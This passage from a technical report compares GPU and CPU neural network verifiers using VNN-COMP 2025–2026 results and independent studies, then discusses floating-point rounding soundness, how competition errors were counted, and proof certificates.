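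Tuning and the choice of benchmarks also affect the scores. Teams can adapt their settings to each benchmark in advance. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one with outside collaborators, and these seven account for half of its 530-point lead over PyRAT. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the team removed every problem that plain CROWN could prove. This made the benchmark harder, but it also guaranteed that a tool like SuperSimple would do badly. SuperSimple proved no properties there, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

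PyRAT's results are the closest thing to a before-and-after test, because it ran on the 64-CPU machine in 2025 and on the GPU machine in 2026. The table compares the problems it settled in each year. The 2025 results come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Benchmark | Problems | PyRAT 2025 (CPU) | PyRAT 2026 (GPU) | α,β-CROWN 2025 | α,β-CROWN 2026 |
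|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 185 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| metaroom (indoor images) | 100 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| malbeware | 150 | 139 | 146 | 150 | 150 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 978 | 1,047 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| sat-relu (logic formulas) | 100 | 59 | 89 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 86 | 119 | 129 | 160 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 194 | 40 | 163 | 194 | 194 |

PyRAT's largest gain was on nn4sys, where it settled four times as many problems after moving from a CPU to a GPU. On CIFAR-100 it gained 33 problems, but α,β-CROWN gained 31 without changing its hardware, so the 2026 problems may have been easier. PyRAT's developers also had a year to improve the program, and we can't separate the effect of their work from that of the GPU. PyRAT had little room to improve on the first three benchmarks because it had already settled more than 90% of the problems on a CPU.

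### Where CPU and exact methods keep up

The ACAS Xu benchmark contains 186 problems. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each. When researchers first verified them, some took days and others never finished. Three GPU tools settled all 186 in 2026 within 116 seconds each. nnenum settled 183 that year, including all 139 provable properties, after settling all 186 in 2025.

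The next table compares nnenum with two GPU verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN (GPU) | NeuralSAT (GPU) | nnenum (CPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 183 | 183 |
| linearizenn (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| collins-rul-cnn (wear of aircraft parts) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| malbeware | 150 | 150 | 149 | 87 |
| metaroom | 100 | 99 | 98 | 52 |
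| tllverifybench (two-input networks) | 32 | 32 | 32 | 14 |
| sat-relu | 100 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| CORA's image classifiers | 180 | 152 | 151 | 22 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 194 | 121 | 22 |

nnenum matches the GPU tools on three of these benchmarks. The networks in linearizenn have only four inputs and those in ACAS Xu only five. The collins-rul-cnn networks have 400 to 800 inputs, but some of the properties vary as few as two of them. When few inputs vary, exact splitting tends to produce far fewer pieces.

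Problems on small networks can still be hard. The lsnc_relu benchmark concerns the stability of a drone controller with six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 of its problems, while PyRAT settled eight, NNV settled nine, and the tools on the CPU-only machine settled none. The tests in *Clip-and-Verify* showed that a benchmark of this kind can take millions of subproblems. Such a search needs high throughput, but PyRAT's result suggests that a GPU alone is not enough.

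NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright each settled all 100 problems in the sat-relu benchmark, where each network encodes a random logic formula with up to 100 variables. Such formulas may suit SMT-style search, and clause learning may have helped NeuralSAT, but the other three GPU tools evidently solved them by other methods.

### Start-up time and the cost of each verdict

Loading Python libraries and preparing a GPU takes several seconds, which can exceed the time needed for the proof. The organisers measured this start-up time on trivial networks and subtracted it from the recorded running times. It was 0.9 seconds for nnenum, 1.7 for Vibecheck, 5.6 for α,β-CROWN and 7.5 for PyRAT.

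Adding it back changes the comparison on ACAS Xu. The table sums the times that Ladner and colleagues reported for the benchmark's first 45 problems, all of which are provable. Because the machines cost the same per hour, the last column is proportional to the cost of each proof.

| Tool | Machine | Recorded time | Start-up for 45 runs | Total | Per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | GPU | 186 s | 77 s | 262 s | 5.8 s |
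| PyRAT | GPU | 73 s | 338 s | 410 s | 9.1 s |
| nnenum | CPU | 491 s | 41 s | 531 s | 11.8 s |
| NeuralSAT | GPU | 546 s | 144 s | 690 s | 15.3 s |

PyRAT is almost seven times as fast as nnenum by recorded time, but with start-up included, its proofs cost only about a quarter less each, and nnenum finishes first on more than half of the problems. Vibecheck is cheaper than both because it starts quickly and never needs much more than five seconds. NeuralSAT takes at least 11 seconds on every problem, which suggests that it runs some fixed stage before it finds a proof.

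nnenum's times vary much more than those of the GPU tools. On this set they range from 1 to 78 seconds, while PyRAT's range from 1.1 to 2.8. Two of the 45 problems take up more than a quarter of nnenum's total. A user with a short deadline for each proof might therefore prefer a GPU tool even when the average costs are similar.

Slow start-up is mostly a software problem. The start-up time of CORA, a GPU verifier written in MATLAB, fell from 10.9 seconds in 2025 to 1.0 second in 2026. The competition restarts each tool for every problem, so on safeNLP's 1,080 problems α,β-CROWN spends about 100 minutes starting up, compared with 16 minutes for nnenum. The organisers are considering a batch mode, in which a verifier would start once and work through many problems. This would avoid most of the start-up time.

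On harder problems, failed attempts take up most of the machine time. The time limits for the nn4sys benchmark total six hours, an average of 111 seconds per problem. α,β-CROWN settled all 194 problems, so it averaged at most 111 seconds of machine time per verdict. nnenum settled 22. If it used the full time limit on the other 172, it averaged more than 14 minutes per verdict.

These comparisons assume that a tool works on one problem at a time. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) points out that a CPU machine can instead run a separate problem on each core, which may use the cores more efficiently. A GPU verifier normally uses the whole GPU for one problem. The competition measures how quickly a tool settles a single problem, so it may understate how many problems a 64-CPU machine could settle in a day.

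### What the competitions reveal about SMT solvers

Neither Marabou, the best-known SMT-based verifier, nor any other conventional SMT solver entered the competition in 2025 or 2026, so the scores don't show how such a solver would compare with a GPU verifier on equal-cost hardware.

NeuralSAT is the closest substitute, since it searches like an SMT solver but computes bounds on a GPU. In 2025 it came second of seven with 1430.2 points out of 1,600, behind α,β-CROWN with 1566.9. It came fourth in 2026, in large part because of penalties for wrong verdicts, and would have finished ahead of PyRAT without them. A verifier that uses clause learning can therefore score highly, at least when it also computes bounds quickly.

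In 2025, a CPU-only tool also ranked well against less capable GPU tools. PyRAT came third with 1228.4 points on the 64-CPU machine, ahead of CORA, which runs its zonotope calculations in batches on a GPU and came fourth with 987.2. nnenum scored 740.3, close to NNV's 796.4. Kaulen and colleagues still concluded that the best tools were converging on linear bound propagation and branch and bound on GPUs.

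### An independent comparison on 79 networks

König and colleagues tested verifiers with default settings, as an ordinary user would run them. They collected 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 classifiers from earlier research and checked each one's local robustness on 100 images. Their main analysis allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.012, or about 3/255. The experiments took roughly 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

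Five of the eight verifiers ran on CPUs: Marabou, nnenum, VeriNet, Neurify and a version of the branch-and-bound method BaB. The GPU verifiers were α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB. All eight are complete for the networks they support.

The table gives the number of problems that at least one CPU verifier or at least one GPU verifier settled, as reported in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025). Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

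| Dataset | Type of network | Problems | Settled by a CPU verifier | Settled by a GPU verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 2,500 | 1,913 | 2,308 |
| MNIST | ReLU and max pooling | 400 | 5 | 128 |
| MNIST | tanh | 600 | 556 | 319 |
| MNIST | sigmoid | 600 | 581 | 307 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 2,500 | 972 | 2,364 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU and max pooling | 100 | 0 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | tanh | 600 | 0 | 497 |
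| CIFAR-10 | sigmoid | 600 | 0 | 547 |

On MNIST, the CPU tools settled 3,055 problems in total and the GPU tools 3,062. The GPU tools did better on ReLU networks, and the CPU tools did better on tanh and sigmoid networks. On CIFAR-10, the CPU tools settled 972 problems and the GPU tools 3,472.

The CPU tools' success with tanh networks came entirely from VeriNet, the only one of the five that supports them. VeriNet uses a form of bound propagation, so its lead on these networks is evidence for its particular algorithm and software, not for SMT solving. It settled none of the tanh problems on CIFAR-10, although the GPU tools found 494 counterexamples there. With so many counterexamples to find, the failure might be due to a software fault or a lack of time as much as to weak bounds.

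Marabou was the only CPU verifier that could handle max pooling, so those two rows compare an SMT-based verifier directly with GPU tools. Marabou settled 5 of the 500 problems, while at least one GPU tool settled 192. This is the clearest evidence in the study against SMT-based verification of image classifiers, though it comes from only five networks and an older version of Marabou with default settings.

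On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, most of the GPU tools' lead consists of counterexamples. The GPU tools found 2,262 counterexamples and 102 proofs, while the CPU tools found 946 and 26. This split is approximate because some verifiers don't return their counterexamples by default, and König classed those cases as proofs. A verifier without a good attack can therefore look much worse than its bounds would suggest. At VNN-COMP 2026, by contrast, SuperSimple's attack kept it close to the winner on counterexamples.

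König and colleagues also measured how much the tools complement each other. One of their measures, the Shapley value, is the average number of extra problems settled when a tool is added to each possible combination of the others. A tool with a modest total can have a high Shapley value if it settles problems that the rest miss. They found that the leading verifiers complement each other strongly and that none was best on every problem. In the 2022 competition, for example, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN performed similarly on fully connected networks, but each settled many problems that the other missed.

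A user could exploit this by running several verifiers side by side and taking the first answer. Each added tool uses more machine time, so a second one is worthwhile only if it settles enough extra problems to justify that time. A user could also train a model to predict the fastest verifier for a given problem and run only that one.

The study by König and colleagues did not use hardware of equal cost. They describe an unbiased comparison between CPU and GPU verifiers as difficult to set up, so they also analysed the two groups separately. Their selection of verifiers dates from the 2021 and 2022 competitions, so it does not cover later improvements to α,β-CROWN, such as the BICCOS cuts and clipping.

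### Where the best verifiers still run out of time

α,β-CROWN left 209 problems undecided in the main track in 2026, and 205 of them came from seven image benchmarks. The largest group, 77, involves vision transformers, which contain products and other operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. CIFAR-100 accounts for another 40.

Verification can also time out on networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, a recent certified-training method, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 problems timed out. For each network, the table gives the share of images classified correctly, the share also proved robust, and the share that timed out.

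| Dataset and perturbation | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

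The undecided problems, 5% on average, used 35 days of running time and can make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. In the first two rows, the wide network has fewer proofs but more than twice as many timeouts. Its true share of robust images could be between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the ordinary network's could be between 66.0% and 72.6%.

Kaulen turned 60 of these problems into a competition benchmark with an average time limit of six minutes per problem. He chose ten problems per network, including three that had timed out at 1,000 seconds and three that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but no tool on the CPU-only machine proved any property.

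## Can a GPU verifier's answer be trusted?

Rounding errors or bugs can make a verifier report a false proof. Rounding affects both the verifier's calculations and the network it is checking, and is harder to control on GPUs. It rarely seems to change the verdict on networks that nobody has tampered with, but someone who controls the weights can exploit it. Bugs can affect verifiers on any hardware.

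### Why one sum can have two answers

Computers store most real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits, so they must round the results of most operations. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so it cannot represent 2^53 + 1. Szász and colleagues show that the order of operations can therefore change the result. If a computer that rounds down evaluates 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right, it loses the 1 in the first step and returns 0. If it evaluates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, it returns 1. Precision can also change the result, as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

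Such losses can accumulate. Under the usual rounding rule, adding 1 to 2^53 a thousand times leaves it at 2^53, while summing the thousand ones first and then adding the total gives 2^53 + 1,000.

A neuron with 1,000 inputs computes a sum of 1,000 products. A GPU divides this sum among many threads and then adds the partial results. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images in the batch. In some programs it also depends on which thread finishes first, so two runs on the same machine can give different results. A multithreaded CPU program can have the same problem.

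A GPU's fastest matrix units also reduce precision. In the TF32 format, they keep only 11 significant binary digits of each input, so 2,049 becomes 2,048. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that some convolution methods, such as Winograd's, replace the usual sums with different operations.

Rounding can break a property that holds for real numbers. The softsign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. But Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller output, about 0.93749994.

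### The verifier's rounding and the network's rounding

A verifier that computes in floating point can return a lower bound that is slightly too high. Directed rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding can only loosen the bounds.

A different error remains even if the verifier uses exact arithmetic. Nearly all verifiers prove properties of an idealised network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network computes in floating point. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap.

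Even with directed rounding, a verifier's bounds may exclude the deployed network's output if the two add numbers in different orders. For example, if a verifier evaluates 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 from left to right, every step is exact and both bounds are 1. That is the correct answer in real arithmetic, but a deployed network that adds 1 to 2^53 first can return 0. If the verifier had used the network's order, directed rounding would have given bounds of 0 and 2, which contain both results.

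Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic produces bounds that contain the deployed network's result if it uses the same order of operations and precision as that network. If the verifier doesn't know the order and precision, it can't guarantee this. It could search for the order that gives the lowest result, but sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general.

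Researchers have built networks whose behaviour depends on the computing environment. One classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running in PyTorch on a GPU, went from 0.11% to 98.11% accuracy when the batch size rose from 1 to 10. The researchers tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on four such networks, and every configuration missed the environment-dependent behaviour in at least two of them. β-CROWN gave the same results on a CPU as on a GPU, so moving the verifier to a CPU did not help.

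Those networks were malicious by design, but Murray (2026) also examined unaltered ones in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a formally verified program that computes in exact arithmetic. The program bounds how fast the network's output can change and certifies an image if the predicted class leads the others by enough. On three networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only for tiny perturbations, from about 4×10⁻⁸ to 2×10⁻⁶. A search through ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual perturbation sizes.

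Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. A search found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates. On similarly altered Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it found counterexamples to 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images. More certificates could be wrong, because the search does not find every counterexample.

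Rounding is therefore less of a risk for people who trained a network themselves than for people who received it from someone else. But the results on unaltered networks may understate the risk for branch and bound. Murray's program uses a loose bound, which usually leaves a wide safety margin. A complete verifier closes a subproblem as soon as the computed bound passes zero, so in a search with a million subproblems, some bounds will probably pass zero by less than the rounding error.

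### Directed rounding on a GPU

In GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues replaced each coefficient of the linear bounds with an interval and used directed rounding throughout. For example, a neuron whose input lies between −2 and 1 has an upper bound with slope 1/3, which floating point cannot represent exactly. GPUPoly can store the nearest representable numbers on either side, and each later step rounds the lower end down and the upper end up.

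Standard matrix libraries do not let a program choose the rounding direction, so Müller and colleagues had to write their own matrix multiplication. Storing intervals doubles the memory needed and more than doubles the number of operations. The speedups of 900 times or more over the CPU version of DeepPoly already include this overhead.

GPUPoly is also designed to account for rounding in the network's own computations. It moves each term in a sum to the next representable number, in the direction that loosens the bound. Müller and colleagues write that the analysis captures every possible order of operations. Szász and colleagues cast doubt on this kind of claim by proving that, for zonotope verifiers that widen sums in the same way, some orders of operations can still give results outside the computed interval. They did not test GPUPoly.

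Directed rounding can also make bounds too loose to be useful. Murray ran GPUPoly on five image classifiers with many layers, and in 32-bit arithmetic it certified almost nothing on four of them. In 64-bit arithmetic, it lost no certificates to rounding. However, GPUPoly's 64-bit mode covers a network that also runs in 64-bit arithmetic, and most networks run in 32 bits or fewer. 64-bit arithmetic is also slow on many GPUs. The V100 runs it at half the speed of 32-bit arithmetic, but on cheaper models it can be tens of times slower than 32-bit.

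Other GPU verifiers offer weaker guarantees. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only on CPUs, so the claim may not cover the proofs PyRAT produced on a GPU machine in 2026. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit option makes rounding errors much smaller, but does not by itself ensure that they never affect a verdict.

### Adding a bound on the rounding error

A verifier can also leave its bounds for the idealised network unchanged and calculate separately how far the deployed network could depart from it. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error in a sum of n products to about

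n · u · (the sum of the products' absolute values),

where u is 2^−24 for 32-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 products, the factor n·u is about 0.00006. The result holds for every order of addition, so the verifier doesn't need to find the worst one. It doesn't cover methods such as Winograd's, which perform different operations.

In the small network, y1 and y2 are sums of two numbers and never exceed 2 in size, so rounding changes each by at most 2·2^−24, or about 0.00000012. The ReLU introduces no rounding error. Adding the two outputs introduces another error of about the same size, for a total below 0.0000004. The idealised network's output never exceeds 2, so the deployed network's output never exceeds 2.0000004 and also satisfies z ≤ 2.5.

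In a deeper network, errors from one layer pass through the weights of all later layers. Murray works out a bound for this in networks made of fully connected layers. If m is the image's lead over another class, ε the size of the perturbation and L a limit on how fast the lead can change, the usual test is m > L·ε. Murray's test is

m > L·ε + E,

where E covers rounding both at the original image and at every perturbed image. The test takes a few milliseconds per image on a CPU. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, but the Python program that runs the test is not itself verified.

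The table shows the percentage of test examples that each version certifies in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic on the example being certified, to measure the actual rounding error and the size of the neurons' values. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

| Network | Ignoring the network's rounding | With the error bound | With the error bound and measurements |
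|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the larger loss there to the inputs, which are very large compared with the perturbation, and not to the size of the network. The EMNIST network has the same architecture but lost only about one percentage point. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certifies nothing. The CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, which makes n·u equal to 1.5, so the error bound is larger than the sum.

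All these networks had special training that keeps L small. Rounding errors might cost more certificates on ordinary networks.

A MILP can represent rounding similarly, by giving each neuron an extra error variable. The first neuron's equation becomes y1 = x1 + x2 + e1, with e1 between −0.00000012 and 0.00000012. A proof then covers every rounding error in that range. However, Gurobi by default accepts constraints violated by up to 0.000001, about eight times the largest error being modelled. A trustworthy proof would need an exact solver or a separate check.

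The most direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues gave eight general-purpose software verifiers 912 problems with known answers, written in C and ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, they answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Even a proof about a C program would not necessarily apply to a GPU, which may perform the operations in a different order.

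Changing the deployed network may be easier. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within known limits. Adding fixed-point numbers is like adding integers, so the order doesn't matter unless the total overflows. Another option is software that always uses the same order of operations and precision, which a verifier can follow exactly.

### Do SMT and MILP solvers do better?

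General-purpose SMT solvers often compute with exact fractions, but Reluplex and Marabou use floating point for speed. MILP solvers also use floating point, and they accept small violations of the constraints. By default, Gurobi treats a variable's value as a whole number if it is within 0.00001 of the nearest whole number.

This tolerance can matter in the constraint a ≤ uδ, which should force a neuron's output a to be 0 when δ is 0. If δ is 0.00001 and the upper bound u is 2, the output can be as high as 0.00002. If the bound is very loose, such as u = 1,000,000, an "inactive" neuron can output as much as 10.

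Such leeway mostly produces false counterexamples, because it adds behaviours that the real network doesn't have. A verifier can catch these by running the network on them. False proofs are more likely to come from rounding errors elsewhere in the solver. For example, a slightly wrong cutting plane can exclude a real counterexample.

Szász and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that targets these numerical weaknesses. It fooled MIPVerify and RefinePoly, which use MILP solvers, and MN-BaB, a GPU verifier. RefineZono stopped with a Gurobi error. The attack did not fool DeepPoly, DeepZ, or the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. Bound propagation did better on this test than verifiers built around a MILP solver, and its rounding errors are easier to control because its sequence of operations is mostly known in advance.

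### Checking a counterexample

VNN-COMP requires a counterexample for every claimed violation, but running the network on that input can still give an ambiguous result. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that contradictory verdicts could then both count as correct. For example, the small network satisfies z ≤ 2 for every allowed input. But if the checker accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the range, x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0 give z = 2.0002, which looks like a violation.

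In 2026, the organisers required every input to lie exactly within its limits. They ran the network on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. If the output violated the property, they accepted the counterexample and rejected any claimed proof. If the output only came within 0.0001 of violating it, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but the counterexample could not overrule a proof.

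ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the limit might pass in one version and fail in another. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule makes the results reproducible but doesn't remove this dependence on software.

### What the error counts mean

Eight of the thirteen tools had results that the organisers counted as incorrect in the main track in 2026.

| Tool | Machine | Incorrect results | Benchmarks |
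|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | GPU | 955 | safeNLP (661) and 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | GPU | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | CPU | 58 | safeNLP (54), malbeware (2), ACAS Xu (1), cersyve (1) |
| SuperSimple | CPU | 14 | sat-relu |
| ACT | GPU | 10 | dist-shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | CPU | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | GPU | 1 | sat-relu |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These error counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they can't be read as numbers of false proofs. Most of Agate's errors came from the bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT's 86 errors on safeNLP may have a similar cause, since those errors and its 573 valid counterexamples there add up to 659, close to the 662 problems that have a counterexample. The published totals are not enough to confirm the cause.

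The table also shows no clear advantage for CPUs. nnenum, which ran on a CPU, had 58 errors, while α,β-CROWN had one despite settling more than twice as many problems. All five tools with no errors ran on GPU machines.

A low error count is weak evidence of soundness, though. The organisers usually learn that a proof is false only if another tool finds a counterexample. For example, SobolBox had only two errors, even though its 204 reported proofs rest only on sampling.

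ACT's results on vision transformers show the same problem. It reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123, but on CIFAR-100 ACT proved 35 and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed most problems that had a counterexample, and warn that the rest may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but they could not be checked in the competition.

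SoundnessBench addresses this problem with properties that have counterexamples, which its designers hid from standard attacks. A verifier that reports one of these properties as proved is unsound, even if no other tool can find the counterexample. The 2026 version has 60 problems on two networks.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
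| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

CORA found none of the counterexamples, but it also didn't report any of the violated properties as verified, which is how a sound but incomplete verifier should behave. α,β-CROWN's only error in the main track was on this benchmark, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed.

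The sat-relu benchmark also has known answers, because its designer knew in advance which of the logic formulas have a solution. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using such answers to judge verdicts in future competitions. Without them, a false proof can go unpenalized if no tool finds the counterexample.

Developers can also look for bugs inside a verifier. ACT, for example, can run the network on sample inputs and check that the results fall within its computed bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals an error, but a verifier that passes every such test may still have bugs.

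### Proof certificates

A proof certificate lets a separate program check a verdict without trusting the verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduced certificates for Marabou that consist of the tree of splits and a Farkas vector for each leaf. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them is a plain contradiction. The Farkas vector lists the weights.

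The proof of z ≤ 2.5 for the small network has three leaves. A counterexample would need z of at least 2.5 and would have to satisfy these equations:

(1) x1 + x2 − y1 = 0

(2) x1 − x2 − y2 = 0

(3) a1 + a2 − z = 0

(4) y1 − a1 = 0, if neuron 1 is active

(5) y2 − a2 = 0, if neuron 2 is active

The outputs a1 and a2 lie between 0 and 2, and an inactive neuron outputs 0. The certificate contains the following weights.

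| Leaf | Weights | Weighted sum | Largest possible left-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | 1 for equation 3 | a1 + a2 − z = 0 | 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 1 for equation 3 | a1 + a2 − z = 0 | 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5 |
| Both active | 1 for each equation | 2·x1 − z = 0 | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 |

At every leaf, the left-hand side must equal 0 but can't exceed −0.5, so no counterexample exists. The checker only has to add up the equations, find the largest value of each sum, and confirm that the leaves cover every combination of active and inactive states. It doesn't need to search or solve linear programs.

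The weights don't have to be exact. If the solver had returned 0.999 instead of 1 for equation 1 at the last leaf, the sum would be 1.999·x1 − 0.001·x2 + 0.001·y1 − z. Its largest value is −0.498, which is still a contradiction. So a solver can find the weights in floating point, and the checker can confirm the proof with exact fractions.

The certificate must also justify the bounds it uses. For example, a1 ≤ 2 follows from y1 ≤ 2, which follows from equation 1 and the limits on x1 and x2. In a real search, Marabou tightens many bounds, and each one needs its own justification.

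This can make certificates very large. An ACAS Xu network has several hundred equations, so one vector can take a few kilobytes, and a million vectors would take gigabytes. Proof minimisation reduces the size by working backwards from the contradictions and deleting facts that none of them depend on. In the example, the first leaf uses a2 ≤ 2, the second uses a1 ≤ 2, and the third uses neither. If Marabou had also recorded that y1 and y2 are at least −2, minimisation could delete those bounds.

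A certificate checker might have bugs too, but it is much simpler than the verifier. Researchers have written a checker for Marabou's certificates in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that the checker is correct. This checker uses exact arithmetic, which is slower than floating point but avoids rounding errors.

Some verifiers save time by replacing the network with a simpler one, which makes certificates harder to produce. Elboher and colleagues split the certificate into a proof that the property holds for the simpler network and a proof that the simpler network covers every behaviour of the original.

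### Certificates for GPU searches

A GPU verifier could save the slopes and multipliers it used to close each subproblem. A checker could then recompute the bounds with exact or directed rounding, without optimising anything. But at 0.37 MB of slopes per subproblem, as on Vorobyov and Ilyushin's six-layer MNIST network, the slopes for a million subproblems would take up around 370 GB.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2026), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, store only the tree of splits. The certificate for the small network would then contain only the split on neuron 1 and, for the case where neuron 1 is active, the split on neuron 2. At four bytes per split, a tree with a million leaves takes about 4 MB. Verifiers that use branch and bound already build such a tree, so recording it takes little extra work, and one checker can handle proofs from different tools.

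The checker has to do more work in return, because it must itself prove, using a MILP solver, that each leaf contains no counterexample. Even solving a linear program for each leaf can take far longer than the original proof. Checking 100,000 leaves would take 64 hours on one core at 2.3 seconds per leaf, which is the time BaBSR needed per subproblem on the CIFAR-10 Base network. The leaves are independent, so 64 cores could finish in about an hour.

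A checker can sometimes skip all the leaves below a node, because its solver computes tighter bounds than the GPU did and may close a node that the GPU had to split. This could save a lot of time, since Gurobi needed far fewer subproblems than β-CROWN on the Base network.

If the checker relies on a floating-point MILP solver, a certificate can expose bugs in the verifier's search but doesn't rule out rounding errors. The checker could get a Farkas vector from the solver at each leaf and confirm it with exact fractions, though this takes more computation. Even then, the proof applies to the idealised network, not to the program that runs on a GPU.

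The longest GPU searches would be the hardest to check. The drone-controller proof from *Clip-and-Verify* has 1.1 billion subproblems. If about half of them were leaves and a checker took a millisecond per leaf, one core would need more than six days. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring a certificate for every proof as a longer-term goal for the competition.
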